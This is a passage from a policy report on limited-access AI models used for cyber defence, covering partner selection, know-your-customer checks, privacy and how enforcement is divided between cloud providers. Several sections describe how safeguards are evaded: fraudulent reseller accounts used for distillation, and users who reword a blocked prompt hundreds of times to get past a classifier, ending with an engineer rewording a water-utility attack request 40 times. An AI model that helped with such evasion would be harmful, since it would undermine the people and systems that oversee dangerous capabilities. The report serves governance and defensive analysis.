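OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber before Glasswing and built it to admit many more people. Applicants who prove their identity get a model that refuses fewer security requests. In April this was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had adapted for defensive work. CyberScoop reported that the programme had grown to thousands of individuals and organisations. According to the summary in *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, OpenAI wanted objective identity checks so that it would not choose arbitrarily who got access. The programme also has different levels of access. OpenAI recommended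 GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most security teams and offered GPT-5.5-Cyber for more specialised needs.

Daybreak is OpenAI's wider programme for cyber defence. It lets security companies put the models into products they sell to others, so defenders without their own accounts can benefit. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes Cloudflare using the models to prioritise flaws and propose patches, and CrowdStrike using them to assess risks in customers' cloud systems. In a related scheme called Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits help open-source projects turn findings into fixes, the stage where Glasswing's open-source work has been slowest. More than 30 projects, including Python, Go and Stenberg's curl, had joined by the time of ITPro's report.

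The two developers' approaches are becoming more alike. Anthropic plans to give Mythos-level abilities to many more organisations through its own Cyber Verification Program. It thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools, which is too many to pick by hand.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

Government officials helped choose individual customers for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing them the model for about a month. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to start with a small group, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios' source said they asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Two days before the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's Sam Altman to make sure every relevant agency had tested and approved the model.

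*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback. Altman put it more bluntly in a memo to employees, quoted by Quartz, which said officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from sending a list to asking permission. The memo is the better guide, partly because Altman had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

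About 20 companies had access at first. They used the model through OpenAI's developer service or Codex, and Quartz, citing Bloomberg, also lists Amazon Bedrock as a route. A long-standing AWS account and a good payment history therefore did not qualify a company for access.

OpenAI planned to admit more companies the following week, and general release followed on 9 July. The 13-day preview was about as long as it takes to patch one serious flaw, so it could not have given defenders much of a lead. It makes more sense as a testing period, because OpenAI had human experts keep trying to break the safeguards and wanted to learn how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work.

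OpenAI complied but said this should not become the normal way to release a model, because it kept the best tools from defenders and everyone else. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, also objected, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the country was abandoning its strategy for winning the AI race.

### The government's list of trusted partners

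On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners", named in an annex to his letter, could use Mythos 5 again. There were more than 100 partners, all American, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). They could also let their foreign employees use the model, but anyone else still needed an export licence. According to The State of AI, Lutnick noted that he could change the list at any time.

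A source told Reuters, in a story carried by Hiru News, that many of the chosen organisations came from Glasswing and many were Fortune 500 companies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but nobody published the rule for choosing them. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that "no one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded".

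The annex had legal effect for only four days, until the government lifted the export controls on 30 June. Officials seem to have remained interested in choosing customers after that. In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and companies are meant to find and fix software flaws together. CNBC then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies get access, and one said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval.

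A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases. The official said that companies take part in tests and meetings by choice, and that they alone decide when to release a model and to whom.

The denial is not accurate for June, because Lutnick's annex named customers and Altman's memo described officials approving them. The evidence for the period after mid-July is weaker, because it comes from anonymous sources who were partly describing plans. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, presented government approval of Glasswing and Daybreak partners as already in force, a slightly stronger claim than CNBC made. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 under what it describes as its own access policy. Officials may have commented on the names privately, or the July plan may have had less effect than the sources expected.

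The August framework should have cleared this up, but the White House has published neither the framework nor a list of partners. Nolan found that much of the industry did not know who was on the list, and there is no reliable public figure for its size. The figures of 20 and 100 come from the two June arrangements and may be a poor guide to the size of a standing list. Companies still want to be on it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

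### Five applicants under two rules

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Five organisations want early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws:

- A browser maker with 200 million users, which writes its own code and has 60 security engineers.
- A rural hospital group with 300,000 patients, which runs other companies' software and has two people looking after all its computers.
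- A regional bank with 2 million customers, its own mobile app and eight security staff.
- A security start-up with 12 employees, four of them foreign nationals, which protects 90 small hospitals and water utilities.
- A retailer that spends $30 million a year on the developer's models and has 40 security staff, but whose code nobody else uses.

The first rule, which resembles Glasswing's, admits an organisation if an attack on code it maintains could affect more than 100 million people. The second is closer to Trusted Access, with one condition added for the example. Applicants must prove their identity, test only systems they have permission to test, and have staff who can act on the findings.

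| Applicant | Rule based on reach | Rule based on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | Admitted | Admitted |
| Rural hospital group | Refused | Refused, for lack of staff |
| Regional bank | Refused | Admitted |
| Security start-up | Refused | Admitted |
| Retailer | Refused | Admitted |

If access goes to the applicant whose software reaches the most people, one well-staffed company gets the model and 200 million people benefit from its repairs. The developer has only one account to monitor. The bank and the hospital are also safer once they update their browsers, but the bank can't use the model to examine its own app, where a flaw could expose every customer. The start-up probably loses most, because larger competitors may already have the model, as CrowdStrike did through Glasswing, and the start-up's clients have a reason to switch to them.

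Verification lets the bank check its app and the start-up check its clients' networks. The hospital group has nobody to run the model or fix the problems it finds, so an account of its own would help it little. It gains only if it hires a firm like the start-up.

The retailer meets the conditions, and its money played no part in that. But if the developer has room for only two customers in the first month, the verification rule does not rank the applicants, and a sales team would have a strong financial incentive to put the retailer ahead of the bank. Ranking applicants by reach avoids this, provided that somebody outside the sales team estimates the reach.

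Officials could also add a condition about nationality. The start-up would have had to lock out a third of its 12 staff under the order of 12 June. All of them could have used Mythos 5 under the list of 26 June if Lutnick had included their employer, though a firm that small is easy to overlook.

### Favouritism

In a Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner uses two hypothetical cases to show what a secret list could allow. In the first, the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. In the second, a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Nothing public suggests that either has happened, but Conner's point is that outsiders could not tell if it had.

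Less dramatic kinds of favouritism are more likely. Officials asked to approve 20 customers in a few days will tend to choose names they recognise. Stan reports that the White House mostly left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed the August framework. The coalition that asked for the framework to be published argues that secrecy helps the largest companies. Organisations can't prepare to meet conditions they don't know, and having staff in Washington makes it easier to ask about them.

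Developers also favour some customers over others. Anthropic gains commercially when a large customer comes to rely on Mythos, and choosing partners privately lets it reward investors and distributors. The harm differs from that of government favouritism because a company that Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI, as it could in the spring. If the government approves both developers' customers, a company it refuses can't get access from either. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, raises the broader concern that decisions about access are moving out of open politics.

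### Leaks from partners

Each partner with early access gives outsiders another possible way to reach the model. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release to approved customers.

The risk of letting an outsider in grows quickly with the number of partners. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of doing so during a preview, the chance that at least one of *n* partners does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 18% for 20 partners, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. The 1% is a guess, and careful partners would do better, but any programme on the scale of Trusted Access has to assume that some outsiders will get in.

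Such a leak is usually temporary, because the outsider gets only the use of an account, which the developer or distributor can close, and not the model weights. Leaked findings are harder to take back. An attacker can use a partner's list of unrepaired flaws with or without the model, and the list stays dangerous until the repairs reach users. A partner's ability to fix flaws quickly therefore matters for security as well as usefulness, and a developer might reasonably refuse an applicant that would only collect findings.

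Officials also worried about Glasswing because it reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications company that they considered too close to China. They may have been right about that company, but applicants would accept such judgements more easily if they knew beforehand which foreign ties would exclude them.

### Written criteria and appeals

Publishing the criteria would be the easiest improvement. Usable criteria could cover what software or infrastructure the applicant protects, whether it has people to repair flaws, how it secures its accounts, and which ownership or foreign connections rule it out. Publishing them would not show an attacker how to use the model. Clear criteria would also let small organisations apply through a security company or industry body, which is probably the only way the rural hospital group would benefit.

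A better argument for keeping the names secret is that thieves could use a published list of organisations with access to a powerful hacking model to decide where to steal that access. The government or the developer could instead publish the number of partners in each industry, then release the names once the model is on general sale. The names would be less useful to thieves by then, but people could still use them to check for favouritism.

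Two proposals would each make it harder to hide a political favour. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure whenever the government restricts a model, let courts review the decision, and possibly give itself the power to overturn it. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight of frontier models into a civilian-led framework. Nolan quotes her as saying that the work belongs where people can see and question it.

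Appeals are difficult to fit into a short preview. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, so a company that won its appeal after that would not have received early access. Deciding eligibility before any particular model is ready would avoid this problem. An organisation could apply once and, if approved, keep its status for a year. If rejected, it could get written reasons and appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. Officials would still need a way to suspend a partner overnight after a leak and hold the hearing afterwards.

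## Checking who a customer is

A rule about who may use a model works only if the seller can tell who is applying. An identity check establishes who the customer is, who owns it and what it will use the model for. Banks call this "know your customer" and began doing it to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains.

Sellers of AI models have a harder time than banks knowing who is using an account. A bank account's holder is usually the person or firm moving the money, but a model account may belong to a company with thousands of staff, a program that runs overnight, or a software firm with users of its own.

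### Legal identity and location

The seller starts with a name and an address. An individual can prove these with a passport or driving licence, and a company with its entry in a public business register. Cloud companies have often asked for much less. They told the US Commerce Department in a 2021 consultation that they had no uniform set of questions for new customers but normally asked for an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

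Customers can get around a check of legal identity with forged or stolen documents. They can also use the genuine documents of a shell company, which does no real business but passes the check because it legally exists.

Sellers estimate a customer's location from the billing address, the country that issued the payment card and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. The bank knows which country issued the card, and whoever runs the service sees the IP address. A customer can hide its location by sending traffic through a computer in another country, and an American travelling abroad can appear to be a foreign customer. For business customers, the IP address may not show where the user is. If a Dutch hospital runs its software in a Virginia data centre, its doctors' requests reach the developer from Virginia.

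### Why nationality is harder

If a French engineer in Ohio and an American colleague use the same office connection and corporate account, neither the connection nor the account shows a user's nationality. The best evidence of nationality is a passport, which each person holds. Their employer may have a copy in its personnel files, but the developer and the cloud distributor normally don't have one.

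Software that uses a model identifies itself with a key, a long password that the seller uses to determine which account to charge. An insurer with 3,000 employees might build one internal assistant and give it one key. The model's developer then sees all the employees' questions as requests from a single customer. The insurer may know which employee typed each question, but it probably never connected the assistant to its personnel records.

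The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that checking logins would not be enough. Foreign staff, contractors and affiliates may reach the model through sales software or coding tools that send requests to it automatically. Autonomous agents further complicate the checks, because it is unclear whose nationality counts when an agent works overnight on a task that several people set.

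The order of 12 June took effect immediately and covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to collect proof of nationality from individual subscribers and persuade each business customer to identify its users, separate Americans from foreigners and give each group different keys. That would have taken at least weeks, so Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

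Anthropic could perhaps have checked nationalities at Mythos 5's few partners within days, but it had no realistic chance of doing so for Fable 5's customers. Lutnick's list of 26 June avoided this problem by approving organisations together with their foreign staff. Sellers can check whether an organisation is on a list much more easily than they can check the nationality of everyone who works there.

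Sellers could prepare for another such order by having business customers set up separate keys for different groups of users. Greenberg Traurig already advises companies to find out which users, business units and countries have access to these models. But the developer would still have to trust each customer to assign users to the correct groups.

### Owners, parents and sanctions lists

A company registered in Singapore may take instructions from a parent in Beijing. Anthropic used to restrict access mainly by region, and Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions where it does not sell. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that the law in those regions can force a company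 to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever it operates and whatever its staff prefer. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the rule as the first such limit by a US AI company.

Commerce has used different tests of ownership for different purposes.

| Rule | Whose ownership or control matters | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms, September 2025 | Companies headquartered in an unsupported region that own more than 50%, or other owners who give such a region control | Anthropic refuses the customer |
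| Commerce's cloud proposal, January 2024 | Individuals who own at least 25% or have substantial control | The cloud company identifies these owners and verifies the foreign ones |
| Commerce's chip rule, November 2026 | An ultimate parent headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China | Suppliers need a licence for chips that will provide the customer with significant computing |

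A percentage threshold can miss control held through a chain of companies. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a Dutch software firm. Multiplying the two percentages gives the Chinese company a 36% stake in the Dutch firm, below Anthropic's 50% threshold. But there is a majority owner at each step, so the Chinese company can probably choose the management of both. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how to count such chains, though its broader ban on companies under the control of an unsupported region would probably cover this one. That ban takes more judgement to apply than the 50% threshold, and customers will find it harder to predict whether it covers them.

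Sellers identify customers from business registers, annual reports and the customers' own statements. Some registers do not show the real owners, and a person can hold shares on someone else's behalf. Ownership also changes after the seller has checked it.

The November 2026 rule covers chips in data centres, not access to a finished model. It applies when a data centre, or several linked ones, provides a customer with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises cloud companies to assess how the rule affects their customer checks. A cloud company that must trace the ultimate parent of every customer renting that much computing could use the same records when it sells access to a model. But most customers who only buy answers from a model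 would fall far below the threshold.

Sanctions lists name the people and organisations a seller may not deal with, and they are the easiest evidence to get because governments publish them. The seller compares the names of the customer and its owners with those on the lists. An innocent customer can share a name with someone listed, and a name written in Arabic or Chinese script can have several English spellings, so the seller can miss a match. A newly registered shell company will not be on any list, so the comparison is of little use until the seller finds out who owns it.

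### Stated use and later changes

The seller can ask what the customer will do with the model and check whether the answer fits the customer's business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls this a "business reality check". A company that claims to do medical research should have registry filings, annual reports or financial statements consistent with that. The paper proposes the check for computing rentals, but a seller of model access could ask for the same records.

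Checking a company's records catches badly made cover stories. It is much less effective against a dishonest employee at a real security firm, because the firm's records are genuine. It also puts new companies at a disadvantage, since a four-month-old start-up has no annual report.

*Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests limiting the work by checking only customers who use more than a set amount of computing. This is a sensible way to find someone training a large model, but a poor way to find someone who wants a finished model to write one attack program, since that may take only a few hundred prompts.

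A customer can pass every check and later be sold, change its business or start reselling access, so sellers keep monitoring their customers. They have the payment history, IP addresses and a record of requests, but a change in ownership may appear only in the business register. *Beyond Training* (below) is one of several 2026 papers that treat such records as a regulatory tool.

### What the sellers ask for now

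*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while people are using them, distinguishes identifying accounts from the full identity check that financial regulators require. It finds that the sellers it examined identify accounts, some more thoroughly than others.

On Bedrock, AWS's access system identifies each customer, and its CloudTrail service keeps the audit log. The log can show which account or employee login sent a request, but the customer's own administrator creates the logins. Google Cloud also keeps audit logs, but logs of who accessed data must be turned on separately. Google monitors for abuse under a standard 90-day arrangement and a separate 60-day arrangement for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

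Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents, biometric data and proof of age only in defined circumstances. Applicants for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber face stricter checks than customers who use the two companies' ordinary models.

### The proposals for cloud companies

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should check their customers as banks do. Under the plan, as summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud companies would verify a large customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. They would also count the hours of chip time each customer used, with warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. They would not need to see the customer's data or code.

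Egan and Heim were concerned with people training powerful models. A customer could evade a limit on chip-hours by dividing its work among several clouds. If the threshold were 1 million chip-hours, with a warning at 500,000, a customer could rent 250,000 from each of four clouds and reach the threshold without setting off a warning.

The Commerce Department published its own proposal in January 2024. It drew on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Under the proposal:

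1. A cloud company would write a customer identification programme and let Commerce inspect a description of it.
2. It would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and IP addresses, and identify the owners of corporate customers.
3. It would use this information to decide which customers and owners were foreign, and verify the identity of those.
4. If it could not verify someone, it would refuse the account, or monitor it while trying again, and eventually close it.

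American resellers would have had the same duties, and cloud companies would have had to require their foreign resellers to check customers too. The proposal would also have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The third step is the weak point. Cloud companies would not have had to verify customers they classed as American, unless a foreign owner joined later or the customer resold the account to a foreigner. A foreign customer who gave a convincing US address could therefore escape verification. Commerce seems to have seen the problem, since it asked whether the data would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

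Companies had already warned Commerce in 2021 about high costs and hackers who could avoid identification. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a cloud provider ignored "market realities" about access to customer information. It wanted industry programmes against abuse to come first. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF agreed with the goal but thought the measures would be ineffective.

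The proposal never took effect. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted, and there is no sign that Commerce has since completed or withdrawn it. By then, President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, which the proposal's parts on AI training and foreign resellers relied on. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could probably revive them.

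Even then, the rule might not cover much access to frontier models. Commerce defined the covered cloud services as those on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who only sends prompts to Claude does not do that. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to check foreign customers who rent servers, and many of those customers also buy access to models. But a customer who buys directly from Anthropic would probably fall outside the rule.

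### Customers in disguise

In the largest published case of evasion, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It is normal for a company to distill its own models, but these companies were not allowed to use Claude at all.

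The customers behind the distillation attacks reached Claude through resellers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Resellers spread their accounts across Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms, and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

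Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily match. Individual prompts also often looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because large numbers of requests for the same narrow things came from many accounts. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges come from its own records and are probably close. Its claim that the three companies were responsible is harder to judge, because outsiders can't examine the technical evidence, and Anthropic uses the case to argue for export controls, which it has long supported. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic said industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which supports some of the attributions.

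The case shows the limits of reviewing accounts one at a time. If a check stops 95% of fraudulent accounts, a reseller who tries to open 20,000 still gets 1,000. Looking for links between accounts works better, because one shared payment card can expose hundreds of them. Anthropic has since tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that resellers exploited most. It also shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and the cloud companies, each of which may see only part of a network.

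### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when few customers are prohibited. Suppose a seller has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are prohibited. Its check catches 95% of the prohibited accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These rates are invented for the example. The check would flag 950 prohibited accounts and 9,990 permitted ones.

The check flags 950 of the 1,000 prohibited accounts. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate accounts, which is 9,990. Only about 9% of the 10,940 flagged accounts are prohibited. If the seller closed every flagged account, it would close more than ten legitimate accounts for each prohibited one.

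The seller could instead give the flagged accounts a second check, such as having a trained person review documents. Suppose this check correctly confirms the flag on 90% of the prohibited accounts it covers and wrongly confirms it on 5% of the legitimate ones. The seller could also run both checks on every account and act if either one flags it.

| Method | Prohibited accounts caught | Legitimate accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
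|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Second check on flagged accounts | 855 | About 500 | 63% |
| Both checks on everyone, acting on either | 995 | About 59,440 | 2% |

Checking flagged accounts a second time clears about 9,500 honest customers, but it raises the number of prohibited accounts that get through from 50 to 145. Acting on a flag from either check lets only 5 prohibited accounts through but flags almost 6% of all honest customers. A seller of an ordinary model would probably act only on accounts flagged twice. For a model that could help shut down a power grid, missing 145 prohibited accounts might be unacceptable, and the seller would do better to admit only customers it had approved.

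At half an hour for each of the 10,940 flagged accounts, the second check would take about 5,500 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for three people.

These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that both checks depend on a public ownership register, and that 2,000 of the wrongly flagged accounts belong to companies from countries without one. Those accounts would fail both checks, leaving about 2,400 legitimate accounts flagged in total, and only 26% of the flags would be right. A second check is most useful when it uses different evidence from the first, for example payment history after a search of company records.

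Flags are also more reliable when prohibited customers make up more of the group. If 500 of 10,000 applicants for a restricted model are prohibited, the first check alone flags 475 of them and 95 legitimate applicants, so 83% of its flags are correct. This is a good reason to reserve the most demanding checks for models like Mythos, which attract more prohibited applicants and have few enough customers for people to review by hand.

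### Privacy and discrimination

Identity checks require many honest people to give the seller sensitive information so that it can find a few dishonest ones. People can change a stolen password, but not their face or date of birth. An AI company may also hold a customer's prompts, which can include medical worries or business plans. Once the company links those prompts to a verified name, a thief or a government can learn much more from them.

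Proposals differ widely in how much they would record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that cloud companies log all access and usage under each user's identity and deny large amounts of computing to anyone unverified. Egan and Heim's count of chip-hours would reveal far less, but it would not detect misuse of a finished model.

Commerce tried to address some privacy objections. It left out national identification numbers, which it considered burdensome and unnecessary, and asked whether cloud companies should delete the data of wholly American accounts. It also said its plan was consistent with European and Californian privacy law. A seller could reduce the risk further by paying a separate company to examine the documents and report only whether the customer is eligible. The passport scans would then be stored separately from the prompts, though a thief could still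 steal the scans.

The discrimination objection is strongest against nationality rules. The June order treated a British hospital researcher the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. After the order, a European Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Defenders of nationality rules can reply that sellers can check a passport but not a person's intentions, and that some governments pressure their citizens abroad. But this is a better argument for restricting companies under such a government's control than for excluding every foreign engineer, including those from allied countries.

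A rule that never mentions nationality can still treat groups unequally. In the example above, the check wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate accounts. Suppose 100,000 of those customers, a tenth of the total, have names or documents that the software reads badly, and the check wrongly flags 5% of them. This group would receive 5,000 false flags, about half of all false flags, and its members would be nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged as other customers. A seller that looked only at the overall rate would miss this disparity, but measuring errors separately for each country and type of document would reveal it.

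Commerce's proposal would have required cloud companies to have a way to help legitimate customers who failed verification, and people whose identity someone else had used to open an account. AI developers could do the same voluntarily. They would have to be careful about how much they explained, because a reseller who learns which detail exposed one account can correct it when opening others.

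## Dividing enforcement between the developer and the cloud distributor

Anthropic alone enforces the terms on admitted customers of its own service. On a cloud platform it shares enforcement with the distributor, and the division depends mainly on who runs the model. AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, and Google runs the version of Claude that it manages. Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry but does not run it. Microsoft said at launch that Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, while customers sign in, set staff permissions and pay through Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

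Customers therefore cannot reliably tell from the bill which company handles their prompts. Google Cloud also sells a version of Claude that Anthropic manages, and Claude Platform on AWS works similarly.

### Who does what on each platform

The table covers Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, the models with the strictest terms.

| Task | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud (Google-managed) | Microsoft Foundry |
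|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Mythos customers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Hold the account and collect payment | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
| Set the rules of use | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic and Google | Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Run the model | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Keep prompts and answers for 30 days | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Read flagged prompts | AWS | Google, and Anthropic if it receives them | Anthropic |
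| Exempt a customer from retention | AWS, with Anthropic | Google, with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic |
| Suspend one customer | AWS | Google | Microsoft or Anthropic |
| Stop the model for everyone | AWS, if necessary at Anthropic's request | Google, if necessary at Anthropic's request | Anthropic or Microsoft |

The last two rows are partly an inference from who runs the servers, because the companies' public documentation does not describe an emergency shutdown.

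Anthropic picks the Mythos customers, but the cloud distributor still has to give their accounts access to the model. On Foundry, customers can use most Claude models with an ordinary API key. For Mythos, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* tells customers to sign in with tokens from Microsoft's identity service. These tokens typically expire after an hour, so a stolen token is much less useful to a thief than a stolen key.

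Before a customer can use Fable 5 through Google Cloud, someone with authority to bind the company must accept a safety contract for each project. Most customers also answer questions about their company and intended use, although Google Cloud does not list this step for customers with a privately negotiated offer.

Regional limits work differently on each cloud. AWS applies a customer's retention setting one region at a time, so a company that has allowed review in Virginia but not in Frankfurt can use Fable only in Virginia. Foundry customers can confine some Claude models to the United States, but not Fable, because Anthropic runs Fable on its own infrastructure and offers it there only as a global service. These settings control where the model runs but do not stop a user in another country from sending a request to it.

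Customers who use Anthropic's models through a cloud must follow both Anthropic's and the cloud's rules of use. When AWS's automated checks find a possible violation on Bedrock, AWS may email the address on the account and ask for an explanation. It can suspend a customer who breaks the terms or does not reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google's staff may also contact the customer before suspending access. A company that has broken no rules could lose access because nobody reads the email sent to its account address.

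Anthropic's live classifiers apply to Fable on every platform. A customer's administrators can add restrictions. On Bedrock, a bank's head office can stop all its subsidiaries from agreeing to human review, and the whole bank then loses access to Fable.

### Why the developer wants the prompts

Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the classifier, 500 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Each prompt may look like an ordinary mistake on its own, but the attack is obvious to someone who sees all 500.

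Customers have good reasons to object. A law firm's prompts can contain a client's secrets, and a bank may have promised regulators that no outside company can read its data. The cloud companies sold Claude partly by promising this kind of privacy. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, as they stood on 12 June, stated that its technology gave it no access to customers' content on Bedrock or Google. Anthropic has since added a section on its most capable models that lets it keep and review prompts and answers. The section overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention, under which nobody stores prompts or answers.

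Microsoft, one of the companies with doubts, limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 the day after launch while its lawyers studied the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cites Reuters and The Verge.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored prompts, but a small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation when, for example, automated systems flag it. The reviewers cannot alter the log of what they opened. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. These limits are sensible, but a hospital or bank may have a duty that forbids sending the data to Anthropic at all.

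### How each cloud handles the 30 days

AWS resolved the conflict on Bedrock by taking over the review. In Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a tester found that the change was in place by the time Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September. Anthropic's contract still lets it process Bedrock customers' prompts, but AWS does not currently share them.

On Google Cloud, it is less clear whether Anthropic receives customers' data. Anthropic tells customers that retained data from Google-managed Claude stays in Google's cloud. But Google Cloud tells customers they must turn on sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. With sharing on, Anthropic's safety team receives prompts and answers in real time, according to Google's logging instructions. Google names only the first versions of the two models in its requirement, so later versions may work differently.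 It is also possible that one company has not updated its instructions. A customer with a duty of confidentiality should get written confirmation of whether Anthropic will receive its data.

Google's strictest security setting, which stops data from leaving a protected project, blocks this sharing by default. Customers who use it have to ask Google's support staff for an exception, so the organisations that protect their data most carefully have the most trouble getting Fable 5.

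On Foundry, Anthropic runs Fable and handles the retained data. A customer that has zero retention for other Claude models needs a separate Azure subscription for Fable. Microsoft has a larger role with the models it sells itself, including OpenAI's. Its staff may analyse prompts to those models for signs of abuse, and large customers with a Microsoft account team can apply to change that monitoring.

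Data retention rules for OpenAI's models also vary by cloud. On Bedrock, AWS keeps only the exchanges that a classifier flags. Google keeps every exchange with OpenAI's flagship models for up to 30 days, in the United States. A customer who sends many prompts that each look harmless therefore leaves a record on Google Cloud but may leave none on Bedrock. An exemption from retention that OpenAI has granted on its own service does not carry over to Google Cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the customer applies through Google, OpenAI decides, and Google applies the exemption to its servers within 24 hours.

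Google sets less strict terms for one of its own models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon that refuses fewer security requests. Google stores the logs inside the customer's environment, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review. Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditions may explain much of the difference, but a bank choosing a model for security work on Google Cloud still has a privacy reason to prefer Google's own.

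Anthropic's longer-term solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it is introducing in phases from autumn 2026. Automated monitoring would continue, but customers could keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control. Until that is ready, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero data retention for their internal business applications, according to its *Covered Models*. On Bedrock, this offer lasts until 31 December 2026.

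The programme suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, because the bank has a strong incentive to preserve the evidence. It is less suitable when the customer itself is the suspect. The temporary exemption has a more immediate weakness, which is that if a thief takes over an exempt account, the live classifiers still work but nobody has the earlier prompts to search.

### One request from customer to government

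Suppose an engineer at an American consultancy asks Fable 5.2 through Bedrock to find a way into a water utility's control software. The classifier blocks the request, and the engineer rewords it 40 times.

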